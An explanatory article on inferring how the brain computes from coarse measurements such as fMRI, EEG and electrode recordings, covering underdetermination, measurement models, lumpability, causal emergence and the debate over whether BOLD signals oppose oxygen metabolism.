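# Inferring how a system computes from coarse measurements of its activity

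## Mechanisms, coarse measurements and the problem of many explanations

To study how the brain computes, neuroscientists use instruments that record only a small part of its activity. A scanner gives one number for a block of tissue containing hundreds of thousands of cells. An electrode picks up a few cells and misses their neighbours. From these signals, researchers try to work out what the individual cells did and how their joint activity produced a percept, a decision or a movement. But several quite different accounts of what the cells did can predict the same signal, so a good fit does not by itself show that an account is right.

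A measurement is coarse when it sums, averages or samples the activity of many parts and so does not determine the state of each one.

### Mechanisms and Marr's three levels

A mechanism consists of a system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts interact to produce a behaviour or computation. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to explain what it takes to understand a mechanism, and distinguished three levels of understanding.

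The most abstract level of explanation describes what problem the device solves and why it solves that problem. The register adds prices. Marr derived addition from the rules of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Addition is the only operation that satisfies all of these rules. Multiplication, for example, fails the first one, because any price multiplied by zero is zero.

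The level below concerns representation and algorithm. The register might store prices as decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits and carry, or convert everything to binary and follow a different procedure. The lowest level is the physical implementation. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's transistors, and Marr mentioned a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard algorithm.

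These levels constrain each other only loosely, so it is hard to infer one from another. Suppose an outsider can attach a power meter to the register's cable but cannot open the case. The meter shows when the register is busy, and perhaps that long bills take more energy than short ones. Both facts are equally consistent with a register that calculates in decimal and one that calculates in binary. Marr urged "extreme caution" in drawing conclusions about algorithms from recordings of neurons, at least until one has a clear idea of what information the system needs to represent. Finer instruments would not necessarily help. Marr thought that someone who recorded single elements inside an ordinary computer would be unlikely to work out what any of them was for.

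### Summing, sampling and averaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is the standard example of a measurement that sums activity across many neurons. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks of tissue called voxels and returns one number for each, the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal, which tracks neural activity indirectly through the blood supply. Weldon and Olman (2020), in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, give a typical voxel size of 2 to 4 mm per side and a cortical density of roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A 2 mm cube would therefore hold about 400,000 neurons and a 4 mm cube about 3.2 million.

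Other estimates are lower. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* (2025) reports about 16,000 to 24,000 neurons in a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres, around a third of Weldon and Olman's density. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, gives an average density of 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, but says a typical 55 cubic millimetre voxel contains 5.5 million neurons, when that density implies 1.1 to 1.7 million. The larger figure looks like a mistake, because it is the result of multiplying the voxel's volume by the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface, about 100,000. The disagreement makes little difference here, since at any of these densities the signal from one fMRI voxel represents between a hundred thousand and a few million cells.

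Electroencephalography (EEG) also sums activity, since its scalp electrodes record the weak electric fields that large populations of neurons produce when they are active in synchrony. *Deep Learning Classification of EEG Responses to Multi-Dimensional Transcranial Electrical Stimulation* (2025) gives its time resolution as milliseconds, compared with 1 to 2 seconds for fMRI. The BOLD response is itself slow, following neural activity by a few seconds and typically lasting about three, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* (2022). However, EEG is poor at locating activity. Tyler, Howarth and Likova write in *Neural Signal Estimation in the Human Brain* (2016) that accurate localisation of EEG signals "remains remarkably elusive", because even simple tasks activate many sources at once.

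Electrode arrays inside the brain lose detail differently. Each reading comes from one cell or a few, but most cells go unrecorded. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the best probes record several thousand neurons at once. Microscopes that detect calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, have recorded about a million of the mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons, at two images a second. Electrodes also don't sample neurons at random. Logothetis points out that they mostly detect large, very active neurons, which are a minority, and that a substantial share of cortical neurons may be silent much of the time.

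Experimenters introduce the remaining kind of coarseness by averaging. Single responses are noisy, so they repeat a stimulus many times and average the responses. In EEG, the result is the event-related potential, the mean voltage at each moment after the stimulus. fMRI also needs averaging. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Conscious Animals* (2006) describes pooling acquisitions over one to two minutes to get a statistically reliable change. Averaging removes noise, but it also removes anything that differs from trial to trial. If a neuron jumps abruptly from 5 to 15 spikes a second at a different moment on each trial, its average response climbs smoothly even though its firing rate didn't do so on any single trial.

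### One reading, several explanations

A small example shows what goes wrong. Imagine a hundred neurons that each fire at 10 spikes a second when a stimulus appears. When the stimulus repeats, one of two things happens: half of the neurons fall silent and the rest carry on as before, or all hundred halve their rate. An instrument that reports only the mean rate gives the same answer in both cases:

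- half silent: (50 × 0 + 50 × 10) / 100 = 5 spikes a second
- all halved: (100 × 5) / 100 = 5 spikes a second

This is called underdetermination, where two or more different mechanisms fit the same data equally well. Better equipment of the same kind would not help, because the mean would still be exactly 5 in both cases even with unlimited repeats and no noise.

The variance across neurons, which is the average squared distance from the mean, does distinguish the two cases. If half the neurons are silent, every neuron is 5 away from the mean and the variance is 25. If all have halved their rate, every neuron is at the mean and the variance is 0. (Real spike counts fluctuate, so the variance in a real recording would be above 0.) A second statistic can thus distinguish explanations that the first cannot, but only if the instrument gives access to it, and a single voxel that covers all hundred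 neurons does not.

Whether the mean and variance together are enough to identify the mechanism depends on which mechanisms are candidates. The table adds one in which a different random half of the neurons falls silent on each repeat.

| When the stimulus repeats | Mean rate | Variance across neurons, one trial | Variance across neurons, after averaging many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same half falls silent every time | 5 | 25 | 25 |
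| All neurons halve their rate | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A new random half falls silent each time | 5 | 25 | close to 0 |

A researcher needs two variances to distinguish halved rates, random silence and fixed silence. The variance computed after averaging over trials does not distinguish random silence from halved rates, and the variance on single trials does not distinguish random silence from fixed silence. Sampling can also make the repetition seem to have had no effect. In the case of fixed silence, electrodes that find only active cells record 10 spikes a second both before and after the repetition.

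A mechanism or parameter value is identifiable if ideal data would rule out every alternative under stated assumptions, including the kind of measurement and the list of candidates. In the example, the mean is not enough to identify the mechanism, but each neuron's rate on each trial is enough if the table lists every possibility. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a review of models that infer hidden patterns from neural recordings, describes identifiability as a central open challenge because the fitted parameters should match true biological mechanisms, but fitting the data does not guarantee that they do.

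The example simplifies a real dispute. Brain responses usually shrink when a stimulus repeats, which neuroscientists call repetition suppression. *Habituation, Adaptation and Prediction Processes in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2023) lists three explanations. On the fatigue account, each neuron responds less, in proportion to its initial response. On the sharpening account, neurons that code irrelevant features stop responding while the others keep firing. On the facilitation account, the neurons process the stimulus faster. In the simulated auditory cortex of *Modeling Neural Adaptation in Auditory Cortex* (2018), synapses that weaken with use cut firing rates by 40% from the first presentation to the second. When the modellers added inhibition from neighbouring cells, rates hardly fell, but 38% fewer neurons responded. Total activity would drop to roughly 60% of its starting value in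 both cases, so measuring only the total with a scanner would be unlikely to distinguish them.

Alink, Abdulrahman and Henson (2018), in *Forward models demonstrate that repetition suppression is best modelled by local neural scaling*, addressed this problem using fMRI data from two experiments, one with faces and one with striped patterns. They simulated twelve possible neural mechanisms for repetition suppression and computed six statistics of the voxel responses, including the mean and the correlations between patterns. No single statistic was enough to identify the mechanism. In both experiments, only one model matched all six statistics with one set of parameter values. In that model, the neurons tuned closest to the repeated stimulus lose the most amplitude. This result is good evidence against the other eleven models but weaker evidence that the remaining one is true, because a combination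 of mechanisms or one outside the twelve might also fit, as Alink and colleagues acknowledge.

### From signal back to mechanism

Alink and colleagues' approach needs a measurement model, also called a forward model, which specifies how underlying activity turns into the recorded signal. In the example of the hundred neurons, the model is y = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀) / 100, where y is the reading and each r is one neuron's rate. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2016) uses a more realistic model for fMRI, in which each voxel's signal is a weighted average of nearby activity and the weights fall off with distance.

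Calculating the reading from the activity is easy with such a model. Inferring the activity from the reading is the inverse problem, and here it means solving one equation for a hundred unknowns, which has infinitely many solutions. Sometimes changing the measurement removes the ambiguity. *Identifying multi-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models with high-density extracellular voltage recordings* (2025) gives a geometric example. The voltage that a small current source produces at an electrode depends on the strength of the current and the distance from the source to the electrode. If all the electrodes lie on one line, a source can move anywhere on a circle around that line without changing any of the readings. Electrodes spread over a flat plane still leave two possible positions, mirror images of each other, and adding a probe outside the plane leaves only one.

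A simple model that fits coarse data well can also make the underlying system seem simpler than it is. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) discusses recordings from mice in which direct dependencies on relatively few other neurons explain more than 90% of the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of a neuron's output. This does not show that the cell merely adds up its inputs, because a recording that reduces the cell to one output is a many-to-one projection, so several stages of nonlinear processing in the cell's branches could produce the same output.

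An encoding model predicts measured activity from features of the stimulus or task, usually as a weighted sum. Researchers fit the weights on some stimuli and test them on others. Decoding predicts the stimulus, task or mental state from the measured activity. Neither is a mechanism, and decoding is especially easy to over-interpret. Several of the models that Alink and colleagues simulated produce better decoding after repetition without any sharpening of neurons' tuning, though some researchers took this improvement as a sign of sharpening.

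An intervention, also called a perturbation in brain research, is a deliberate change to part of a system, made to see what else changes. It can distinguish between explanations that passive recording cannot. If two areas become active together, one may drive the other, or both may follow a third that nobody recorded. Silencing one of them helps to tell which. When the modellers stopped the synapses in the auditory simulation from weakening and left everything else alone, firing rates no longer fell, which tied the effect to that weakening. Researchers can run similar tests in living animals with optogenetics, which uses light to activate or silence chosen neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues see a pressing need for data from such interventions, because passive recordings alone often fail to determine the parameters of a brain model.

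### Artificial networks and the order of the work

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from its inputs. Researchers can read every activation exactly and change any of them, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that the difficulties of neuroscience recur there. A network can carry information that it never uses for its task. When researchers disable one component, others may partly compensate, so the observed effect reflects the response of the whole network as well as the role of the missing part. Researchers can also break the same activations down into different sets of features, none of them uniquely correct. Even when they know exactly what each unit did, they still have to work out which groups of units count as the parts of the mechanism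 and what those parts do.

For a brain, or any system that one can observe only coarsely, the work falls into six steps:

1. Decide which behaviour needs explaining and at which of Marr's levels, and write down the rival mechanisms.
2. Build a measurement model that turns each mechanism into a predicted signal.
3. Find out which rivals predict the same data, and what successful decoding would and would not rule out.
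4. Compare the rest against the recordings.
5. Try the method on a system whose mechanism is already known, such as a simulated network or a microprocessor.
6. Add stronger evidence: interventions, wiring diagrams and finer recordings.

The search for mechanisms that predict the same signal comes before the comparison of candidates, because ranking such mechanisms by fit cannot distinguish between them. Learning this before collecting the data saves work. In artificial networks the measurement model matters much less, so the effort goes into reading the activations and then testing the proposed mechanism by intervention.

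## Choosing the level of explanation and the rival mechanisms

The question "How does the brain recognise a word it has seen before?" is too loose to answer with a scanner, because it leaves open which of Marr's three levels the answer should be at. The same data can be useful at one level and useless at another. Measuring the total activity of whole brain regions might show whether recognition involves one process or two, but is very unlikely to show which synapses store the word.

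The question also needs rival answers, because a result supports one mechanism only if it was less likely under another. Chatham (2013), in *The consistency fallacy and failures of theory embellishment*, points out that this comparison works even for a theory that makes no prediction about the brain. Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes, and the theory with no prediction gives each a probability of 0.25, while a rival gives 0.7 to the first outcome and 0.1 to each of the others. The first outcome would favour the rival by 2.8 to 1 (0.7/0.25), and any other would favour the theory with no prediction by 2.5 to 1 (0.25/0.1). But if every theory under consideration gives all outcomes the same probability, no outcome can favour any of them. A claim such as "this region is involved in memory" can't be compared in this way at all until someone states an alternative.

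### Can brain scans decide between theories of cognition?

Coltheart (2006), in *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, concluded that no imaging study had yet distinguished between competing psychological theories. As the philosopher Martin Davies sets out the argument, theories in cognitive psychology describe modules, representations and algorithms, not neurons, and so make no predictions about neurons. If that is right, a scan cannot be evidence for or against such a theory.

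In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013), Coltheart allowed that a theory could make predictions about scans if someone added explicit proposals about how cognition relates to the brain, though the test is then only as good as those proposals. Coltheart also warned of the "consistency fallacy", which is counting a result in favour of a theory without showing that the experiment could have come out against it. The fallacy seems to be common. *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories* (Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher, 2013) cites a survey of fMRI studies from 2007 to 2011, in which 89% aimed to localise a process and 11% to test a theory. The surveyors found the fallacy in about half of the theory-testing studies, so by their count roughly one study in twenty fairly tested a theory.

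Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, described a test that works with coarse data. The researcher finds two conditions that differ in whether some process is present according to one theory, but not according to its rival. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity over the brain, that is evidence for the first theory. The researcher doesn't need to know beforehand what any region does, whereas reverse inference, from an active region to a mental process, requires that knowledge. Forward inference does assume that, within one experiment, a process uses the same regions in every condition. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* similarly argues that cognitive theories rarely predict where activity will be, but nearly always imply which tasks share processes, and therefore which activity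 maps should look alike.

Henson's example comes from recognition memory. Some psychologists think that recognition draws on two processes, recollection of a specific episode and a bare sense of familiarity. Others think that it depends on a single quantity, memory strength, and that people say they "remember" a word when its strength is high and just "know" it when its strength is moderate. In an fMRI experiment, Henson and colleagues found that a region of the posterior cingulate cortex was more active for Remember than for Know judgements. A region in the right frontal cortex showed the reverse. In each region, activity was also higher for at least one of the two judgements than for unstudied words.

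These results are hard to explain with the single-strength theory, in which strength increases from unstudied words through Know to Remember. A region should then respond most to Remember if its signal rises with strength, or to unstudied words if its signal falls with strength. But the frontal region responded most to Know, the middle category.

A signal that peaks at intermediate strength would still fit, and a follow-up experiment suggested why the signal might peak there. Henson and colleagues suspected that the frontal region was active when people checked a doubtful memory, so they asked participants how confident they were. The frontal region responded most to low-confidence judgements, whether the answer was "old" or "new", while the posterior cingulate region responded most to confident "old" answers. A theory with a single memory strength plus a checking process can explain both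 experiments.

Coltheart cited this reinterpretation against the original claim. Henson (2006) replied in *What has (neuro)psychology told us about the mind (so far)?* that the reinterpretation was a third theory, because it has two processes, only one of them specific to memory. Henson also cited later studies that controlled for decision processes and still found different regions for familiarity and recollection. The first experiment therefore did not decide between the original rivals. Given Henson's assumption, it counted against the plain version of the single-strength theory and pushed its defenders to add a process, but it did not show that the added process was a second kind of memory. Henson also conceded that the single-strength theory may be a theory of decisions, in which case several kinds of memory could feed into one strength. This supports Coltheart's point that a theory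 has to say more about the brain before a scan can test it.

Coltheart's own examples of successful tests came from behaviour and brain damage, and at least one of them is open to the same kind of reinterpretation. In that example, two theories disagree about whether people need to know the meaning of a rare, irregularly spelled word, such as "yacht", to read it aloud correctly. Coltheart cited four patients who had impaired knowledge of meanings but read irregular words normally. Henson countered with 48 patients with semantic dementia, which erodes knowledge of meanings. The worse their knowledge was, the worse they read irregular words. Three of them read these words normally at first, but stopped doing so as the disease progressed.

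Henson took these data to favour the theory that meaning is necessary. That seems too strong, because a spreading disease could damage two separate systems at about the same time and produce the same correlation. But the data weaken the inference from the four patients, whose reading might also have declined later. Most behavioural evidence would also fail if a single result had to settle a dispute before it counted. Mather and colleagues cite a review of 13 prominent controversies in psychology that found only one clear resolution, which came from neuroimaging.

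They also describe an experiment that does better by Coltheart's standard. It tested whether attention selects locations, features or whole objects. Participants saw a transparent face on top of a house, with one of the two moving. Suppose the house moves and the participant attends to its motion. If attention selects locations, activity should rise equally in the regions that respond to houses and to faces, because both pictures are in the same place. If it selects features, activity should rise only in the region that responds to motion. If it selects objects, activity should also rise in the house region, and more than in the face region. The results matched the last prediction. They could have matched either of the others instead, so treating them as evidence for object selection does not commit the consistency fallacy. However, the experiment relied on earlier work showing what the regions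 respond to, and the BOLD signal is too slow to show whether attention selected the whole object at once or began with the motion and then spread.

Rival mechanisms are easier to test when they are written as equations. *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging* (Friston and Dolan, 2010) discusses two proposals about why people try unfamiliar options. The brain might add a bonus to the value of options with uncertain outcomes, or to the value of new ones. One fMRI study found no sign of an uncertainty bonus. Another found that people initially overvalued new options, and that signals in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, were higher for these options. But participants' choices agreed with the scans in both studies, so Coltheart could fairly ask how much the scans added.

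### When the coarse level has laws of its own

So far, coarse data have served as indirect evidence about something else. But sometimes the coarse level follows laws of its own, and a researcher may be able to explain it without knowing the details underneath.

Imagine a system that moves at random between three states, A, B1 and B2. It is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. An instrument cannot distinguish B1 from B2 and reports both as B. If the system is in B1 with probability w when the instrument reads B, the chance of moving from B to A is:

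P(B → A) = w × P(B1 → A) + (1 − w) × P(B2 → A)

If both states move to A with probability 0.3, the answer is 0.3 for every w. The merged system is then a proper Markov chain, and the original chain is lumpable. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5 instead, the merged rate depends on the split:

- even split: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30
- 90:10 split: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

In this second case, the merged system can also appear to have a memory. Suppose the system never moves directly between B1 and B2. The longer it stays in B, the more likely it is to be in B1, because it leaves B1 more slowly than B2. If it is equally likely to start in B1 or B2, its chance of moving to A is 0.30 on the first step and, as long as it remains in B, 0.24 on the second and 0.19 on the third.

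Because of lumpability, the coarse record is enough to learn the exact law needed to predict A and B. But that law is the same whatever the split between B1 and B2, so the coarse record contains no information about the split inside B.

A coarse record without memory also doesn't prove that the details are irrelevant. If the system still leaves B1 with probability 0.1 and B2 with probability 0.5, but lands in either with equal chance whenever it enters B or stays there, the split is always even and the record looks like a Markov chain with a rate of 0.30. Yet an experimenter who put the system into B1 would see it leave with probability 0.1. This is weak lumpability, in which the coarse record is Markov only for particular starting conditions, whereas strong lumpability requires it to be Markov for all of them.

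In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use these ideas to define when a level of a natural system works like software, which follows the same rules whatever the individual transistors are doing. A coarse level is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does. To define causal closure, they group microscopic histories that give the same forecast for the coarse level, and group coarse histories the same way. The level is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They also define computational closure, in which the simplest automaton that generates the coarse data is a coarse-grained version of the one that generates the microscopic data. When the coarse state depends only on the current microscopic state, either of the first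 two implies computational closure, but not the reverse.

One example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose neurons are each on (+1) or off (−1). A stored memory is a pattern p of such values. The overlap between the current activity X and a pattern is Z = (1/n) Σ pᵢXᵢ, where n is the number of neurons. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated activity. Because the connection strengths come from the stored patterns, the input to neuron j is the sum of pⱼZ over all the patterns. The overlaps therefore determine the probabilities for the next step, regardless of which neurons produced them.

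A scanner might miss the relevant level even in this case, which looks ideal for coarse measurement. The overlap counts each neuron with a plus or minus sign that depends on the pattern, while a voxel adds them all with the same sign. If half the neurons in a pattern are on, perfect recall and the exact opposite pattern both give a mean of 0, although their overlaps are 1 and −1. A closed level helps only if the instrument measures its variables. Closure can also be trivial, since pure noise satisfies the informational and causal definitions. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, and that when observation is incomplete, causal closure is only a best guess about what drives the system.

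In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) argues that closure shows only that a coarse description is valid, and that causal emergence also requires causes and effects to be more reliably linked at the coarse level than at the fine one. Hoel and colleagues' original 2013 theory measured this using effective information, which is the number of bits the starting state gives about the next state when the system is put into every state equally often.

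For example, a system might have four states. Each of the first three is followed by any of those three with equal probability, while the fourth always stays put. The next state has 2 bits of uncertainty overall and ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits on average once the starting state is known, so the effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states leaves two states that each stay put, which raises the effective information to 1 bit.

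This gain depends on how often the experimenter chooses each state. Choosing the four fine states equally often starts the system in the merged group three-quarters of the time, while choosing the two coarse states equally often starts it there half the time. If the fine-level experimenter also starts the system there half the time, the fine level gives exactly 1 bit and the gain vanishes. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the criticism that there is no empirical reason to prefer a uniform distribution. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) found emergence with every measure it assessed, except for overall effective information under the observed distribution of states. The emergence occurred mainly where the fine level was noisy.

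Hoel's 2025 version addresses this by removing the dependence on the number of states. One of its measures in effect divides the information by the maximum that a description of that size could carry. In the example with matched interventions, the fine level scores 1/2 and the coarse level 1/1, so the coarse level scores higher again. But the higher score now means that a larger share of the description's distinctions matter, which is a weaker claim than that the coarse level carries more information.

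Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that interventions on Hoel's coarse variables can be ambiguous. In the second version of the three-state system, for example, setting the system to B could give a rate of 0.30 or 0.14, depending on how one does it. Hoel now discards coarse descriptions that are inconsistent with the fine dynamics, which should exclude such cases. A more practical obstacle for brain research is that the calculation requires the microscopic dynamics and the correct grouping of states, and observational studies usually have neither. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later versions of the theory also require coarse states to predict fine ones to a set accuracy. A coarse level can have a perfect law and still fail this requirement, for example when knowing that the system is in B does not help predict whether it is in B1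 or B2.

### Recovering population parameters from population data

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by asking about populations of neurons from the start. In *Inference of a Mesoscopic Population Model from Population Spike Trains*, René, Longtin and Macke (2019) simulated a network of spiking neurons, added up the spikes in each population and fitted a model to these totals alone. The model is mesoscopic, meaning that its scale lies between single cells and whole brain areas. It treats each population as a pool of identical neurons and predicts the pool's activity using equations that other researchers had derived from the behaviour of single neurons.

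René and colleagues recovered 14 parameters, including connection strengths and the neurons' time constants, for a model with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. In a separate test where the mesoscopic model generated the data, errors ranged from 5% to 22%, and using more than 5 to 7 seconds of activity (roughly 20,000 spikes) did not improve the estimates. They then fitted a model of four populations in two layers of cortex, with 36 parameters, 16 of them connection strengths. It predicted population activity accurately, even after they removed an external input present during fitting. The estimates of connections onto one of the layers were less accurate.

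René and colleagues knew in advance the form of the equations, which population each neuron belonged to, and the exact external input over time. They also fixed the resting and threshold voltages at known values, because the data could not determine them. A neuron's chance of firing depends on its voltage minus the threshold, divided by the noise level, so doubling every voltage and the noise leaves that chance unchanged. When they tried to infer these values instead, the fits did not converge. The simulated neurons also mostly satisfied the model's assumptions. When abrupt inputs made those assumptions hold less well, the fitted model exaggerated the network's oscillations.

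Real populations contain varied neurons, so René and colleagues also tried giving the simulated cells different time constants. The mesoscopic model predicted the activity poorly when they gave it the true averages. Fitting all 14 parameters worked much better, but the fitted values partly compensated for the model's false assumption that the neurons were identical. A model like this could therefore predict a population's activity well in real tissue even if its parameters differ from the cells' true averages.

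## Modelling how neural activity becomes a measured signal

René and colleagues could count every spike in the populations they simulated. An fMRI scanner instead detects a change in the blood that neural activity causes through several steps, so a measurement model for fMRI has to cover each step.

### From synapses to the BOLD signal

Neurons communicate at synapses, where a signal from one cell slightly raises or lowers the voltage of another. If the voltage of the receiving cell gets high enough, it fires a spike, which carries the signal on to further cells. The usual account of what follows has five steps:

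1. Synaptic activity and spikes move charged particles across the cell's membrane. Pumping them back takes energy, so the tissue uses more oxygen.
2. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, releases its oxygen and becomes deoxyhaemoglobin.
3. Nearby vessels widen and more fresh blood arrives. In percentage terms, flow typically rises two to four times as much as oxygen use.
4. The extra blood brings more oxygen than the tissue needs, so the amount of deoxyhaemoglobin falls.
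5. Deoxyhaemoglobin disturbs the scanner's magnetic field. When there is less of it, the BOLD signal rises.

Extra blood flow raises the BOLD signal, while extra oxygen use on its own would lower it. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured all three in 40 people doing mental arithmetic. Where the BOLD signal rose, it rose by 0.37%, blood flow by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%. At rest, grey matter extracts about 39% of the oxygen that reaches it. These changes would lower that to 39% × 1.031/1.065, or about 38%.

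Blood flow also changes for reasons largely unrelated to local computation. In mice, the activity of neurons linked to arousal helps explain the brain's blood flow, The Transmitter reported in 2026. The signal can also be strongest some distance from the active cells, because deoxyhaemoglobin drains into veins. *The link to steady-state oxidative metabolism and hemodynamics varies across rs-fMRI metrics* (2025) cites work using a scanner with a very strong magnet, in which the BOLD response was twice as large in veins as in brain tissue.

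### Synaptic input or spikes?

The first step does not distinguish synaptic activity from spikes, but the difference matters for studying computation. Synaptic activity mostly reflects an area's input and internal processing, while spikes carry its output to other areas. Logothetis, Pauls and colleagues (2001), in *Neurophysiological investigation of the basis of the fMRI signal*, were the first to record both kinds of activity with electrodes during an fMRI scan. They showed rotating chequerboards to ten anaesthetised monkeys and recorded from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

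Researchers split the electrode signal by frequency. The slower part, from 40 to 130 Hz, is the local field potential, which mainly reflects synchronised input to cells within a few millimetres. The faster part, from 300 to 1,500 Hz, reflects spikes from cells within a few hundred micrometres.

At about a quarter of the sites, spiking returned to its baseline rate within two to four seconds, although the chequerboard was still on the screen. The local field potential and the BOLD signal stayed high at these sites. Logothetis and colleagues never saw sustained spiking without a field potential. They concluded that BOLD reflects an area's input and local processing more than its output.

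Their other main comparison was much closer. They used each neural signal to predict the BOLD response, assuming that every moment of activity adds a blood response of the same shape:

y(t) = h(0)x(t) + h(1)x(t − 1) + h(2)x(t − 2) + …

Here x is the neural activity, y is the BOLD signal and h describes how the blood responds to a brief burst of activity. On average, the field potential explained 52% of the variance in the BOLD signal and spikes explained 45%. Since the two neural signals usually rise and fall together, a BOLD response in an ordinary experiment is weak evidence of which one caused it. Logothetis and Wandell (2004) later described BOLD as measuring a mixture of spikes and the continuous voltages across cell membranes.

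Logothetis and colleagues also found that h differed between animals and between recording sites. This makes it hard to infer the order of events. If the blood responds a second later in one region than in another, the first region will seem to become active later even when the neurons in both were active at the same time. Dynamic causal modelling, a method for inferring how regions influence each other, therefore estimates a separate blood response for each region.

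### How one change in oxygen use can raise or lower the signal

The Davis model describes the later steps in a single equation. Let f be blood flow during a task divided by its baseline value, and m the same ratio for oxygen use. The concentration of deoxyhaemoglobin in the blood then changes by a factor of about m/f, because more oxygen use produces it and more flow dilutes it. Higher flow also swells the vessels, so the volume of blood changes by a factor of f^α. An exponent β accounts for how the deoxyhaemoglobin in small vessels affects the signal. Multiplying f^α by (m/f)^β gives the equation:

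change in BOLD = M × [1 − f^(α−β) × m^β]

M is the largest possible increase, which would occur if all the deoxyhaemoglobin disappeared. Epp and colleagues plotted the model with M = 5.5%, α = 0.23 and β = 1.3, and used it to show that the BOLD signal can fall while the tissue uses more oxygen. In their example, oxygen use rises by 23% and flow by only about 5%:

5.5% × [1 − 1.05^(−1.07) × 1.23^1.3] = 5.5% × [1 − 0.949 × 1.309] ≈ −1.3%

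The table adds some other cases, calculated with the same values.

| Change in oxygen use | Change in blood flow | Predicted BOLD change |
|---|---|---|
| +23% | +46% | +0.7% |
| +23% | +29% | 0 |
| +23% | +5% | −1.3% |
| none | −18% | −1.3% |
| −10% | −28% | −1.3% |

In the first three rows, oxygen use rises by the same amount, but the signal rises, stays the same or falls. Blood flow has to rise slightly more than oxygen use to keep the signal level, because the swollen vessels hold more blood and so more deoxyhaemoglobin. In the last three rows, the signal drops by the same amount while oxygen use rises, stays the same or falls. This is another case of underdetermination, because one BOLD measurement cannot determine two unknowns.

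Measuring blood flow separately makes it possible to calculate the change in oxygen use, provided that α, β and M are known. Those constants are uncertain too. Epp and colleagues estimated α and M from their own data as 0.38 and 11.2%, which would change the fall from 1.3% to 2.8%. M scales the result without changing its sign. But M depends on how much oxygen the tissue extracts at baseline, so a signal twice as large in one region as in another doesn't imply twice the change in oxygen use.

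A 23% rise in oxygen use is much larger than the typical changes in the study. A more realistic example is the voxels whose BOLD signal rose when people recalled an event from their own lives and fell when they did arithmetic. During recall, BOLD rose by 0.32%, blood flow by 5.9% and oxygen use by 3.5%. During arithmetic, BOLD fell by 0.29% and blood flow by 0.5%, but estimated oxygen use rose by 1.7%. Someone with only the BOLD data would probably conclude that these voxels became less active during arithmetic.

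### How often does BOLD change in the wrong direction?

Epp and colleagues called a voxel discordant if its BOLD signal and its oxygen use changed in opposite directions. They compared arithmetic with a simple letter task and classed about 40% of the voxels with significant BOLD changes as discordant. The share was 31% where the signal rose and 66% where it fell. In a replication with ten people, which used the same voxel size across the different scans, the share was 40% in both cases.

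The Technical University of Munich announced the result under the headline *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025), and stated that activity fell in about 40% of cases where the signal rose. That overstated the main finding, which was 31%. When recall was compared with the letter task, the figure was 12%.

A more serious problem is that Epp and colleagues had to estimate oxygen use from other quantities. They multiplied blood flow by the fraction of oxygen extracted and by the oxygen content of arterial blood, and for the voxel-by-voxel analysis they derived the change in extraction partly from the BOLD signal itself. Errors in measuring flow can easily reverse the sign of the estimated change in oxygen use. Suppose extraction falls by 3% and flow rises by 6%. Oxygen use rises by about 3%, since 0.97 × 1.06 = 1.028. If noise makes the rise in flow look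 like 2%, the estimate becomes a fall of about 1%.

Huth (2026) showed with a simulation that moderate noise could produce about 40% discordance even if BOLD and oxygen use always changed in the same direction. For example, if the true change in a voxel is a quarter of the standard error of its estimate, and the noise follows a normal distribution, the estimate has the wrong sign 40% of the time.

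*Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (2026) tested this explanation on the original data, using the 38 participants with complete records. Comparing group averages, as Epp and colleagues had done, again gave a discordance rate of about 35%. But when the reanalysts labelled a voxel only if its change in oxygen use differed significantly from zero, most voxels had no label:

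| Voxels with a significant BOLD change | Same direction | Opposite direction | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| BOLD rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| BOLD fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

Participants differed in whether BOLD and oxygen use changed in the same direction. In an average voxel, the two did so in 54% of people, barely more than chance. Only 75 of 19,190 voxels departed significantly from an even split, with the same direction more common in 65 and opposite directions more common in 10.

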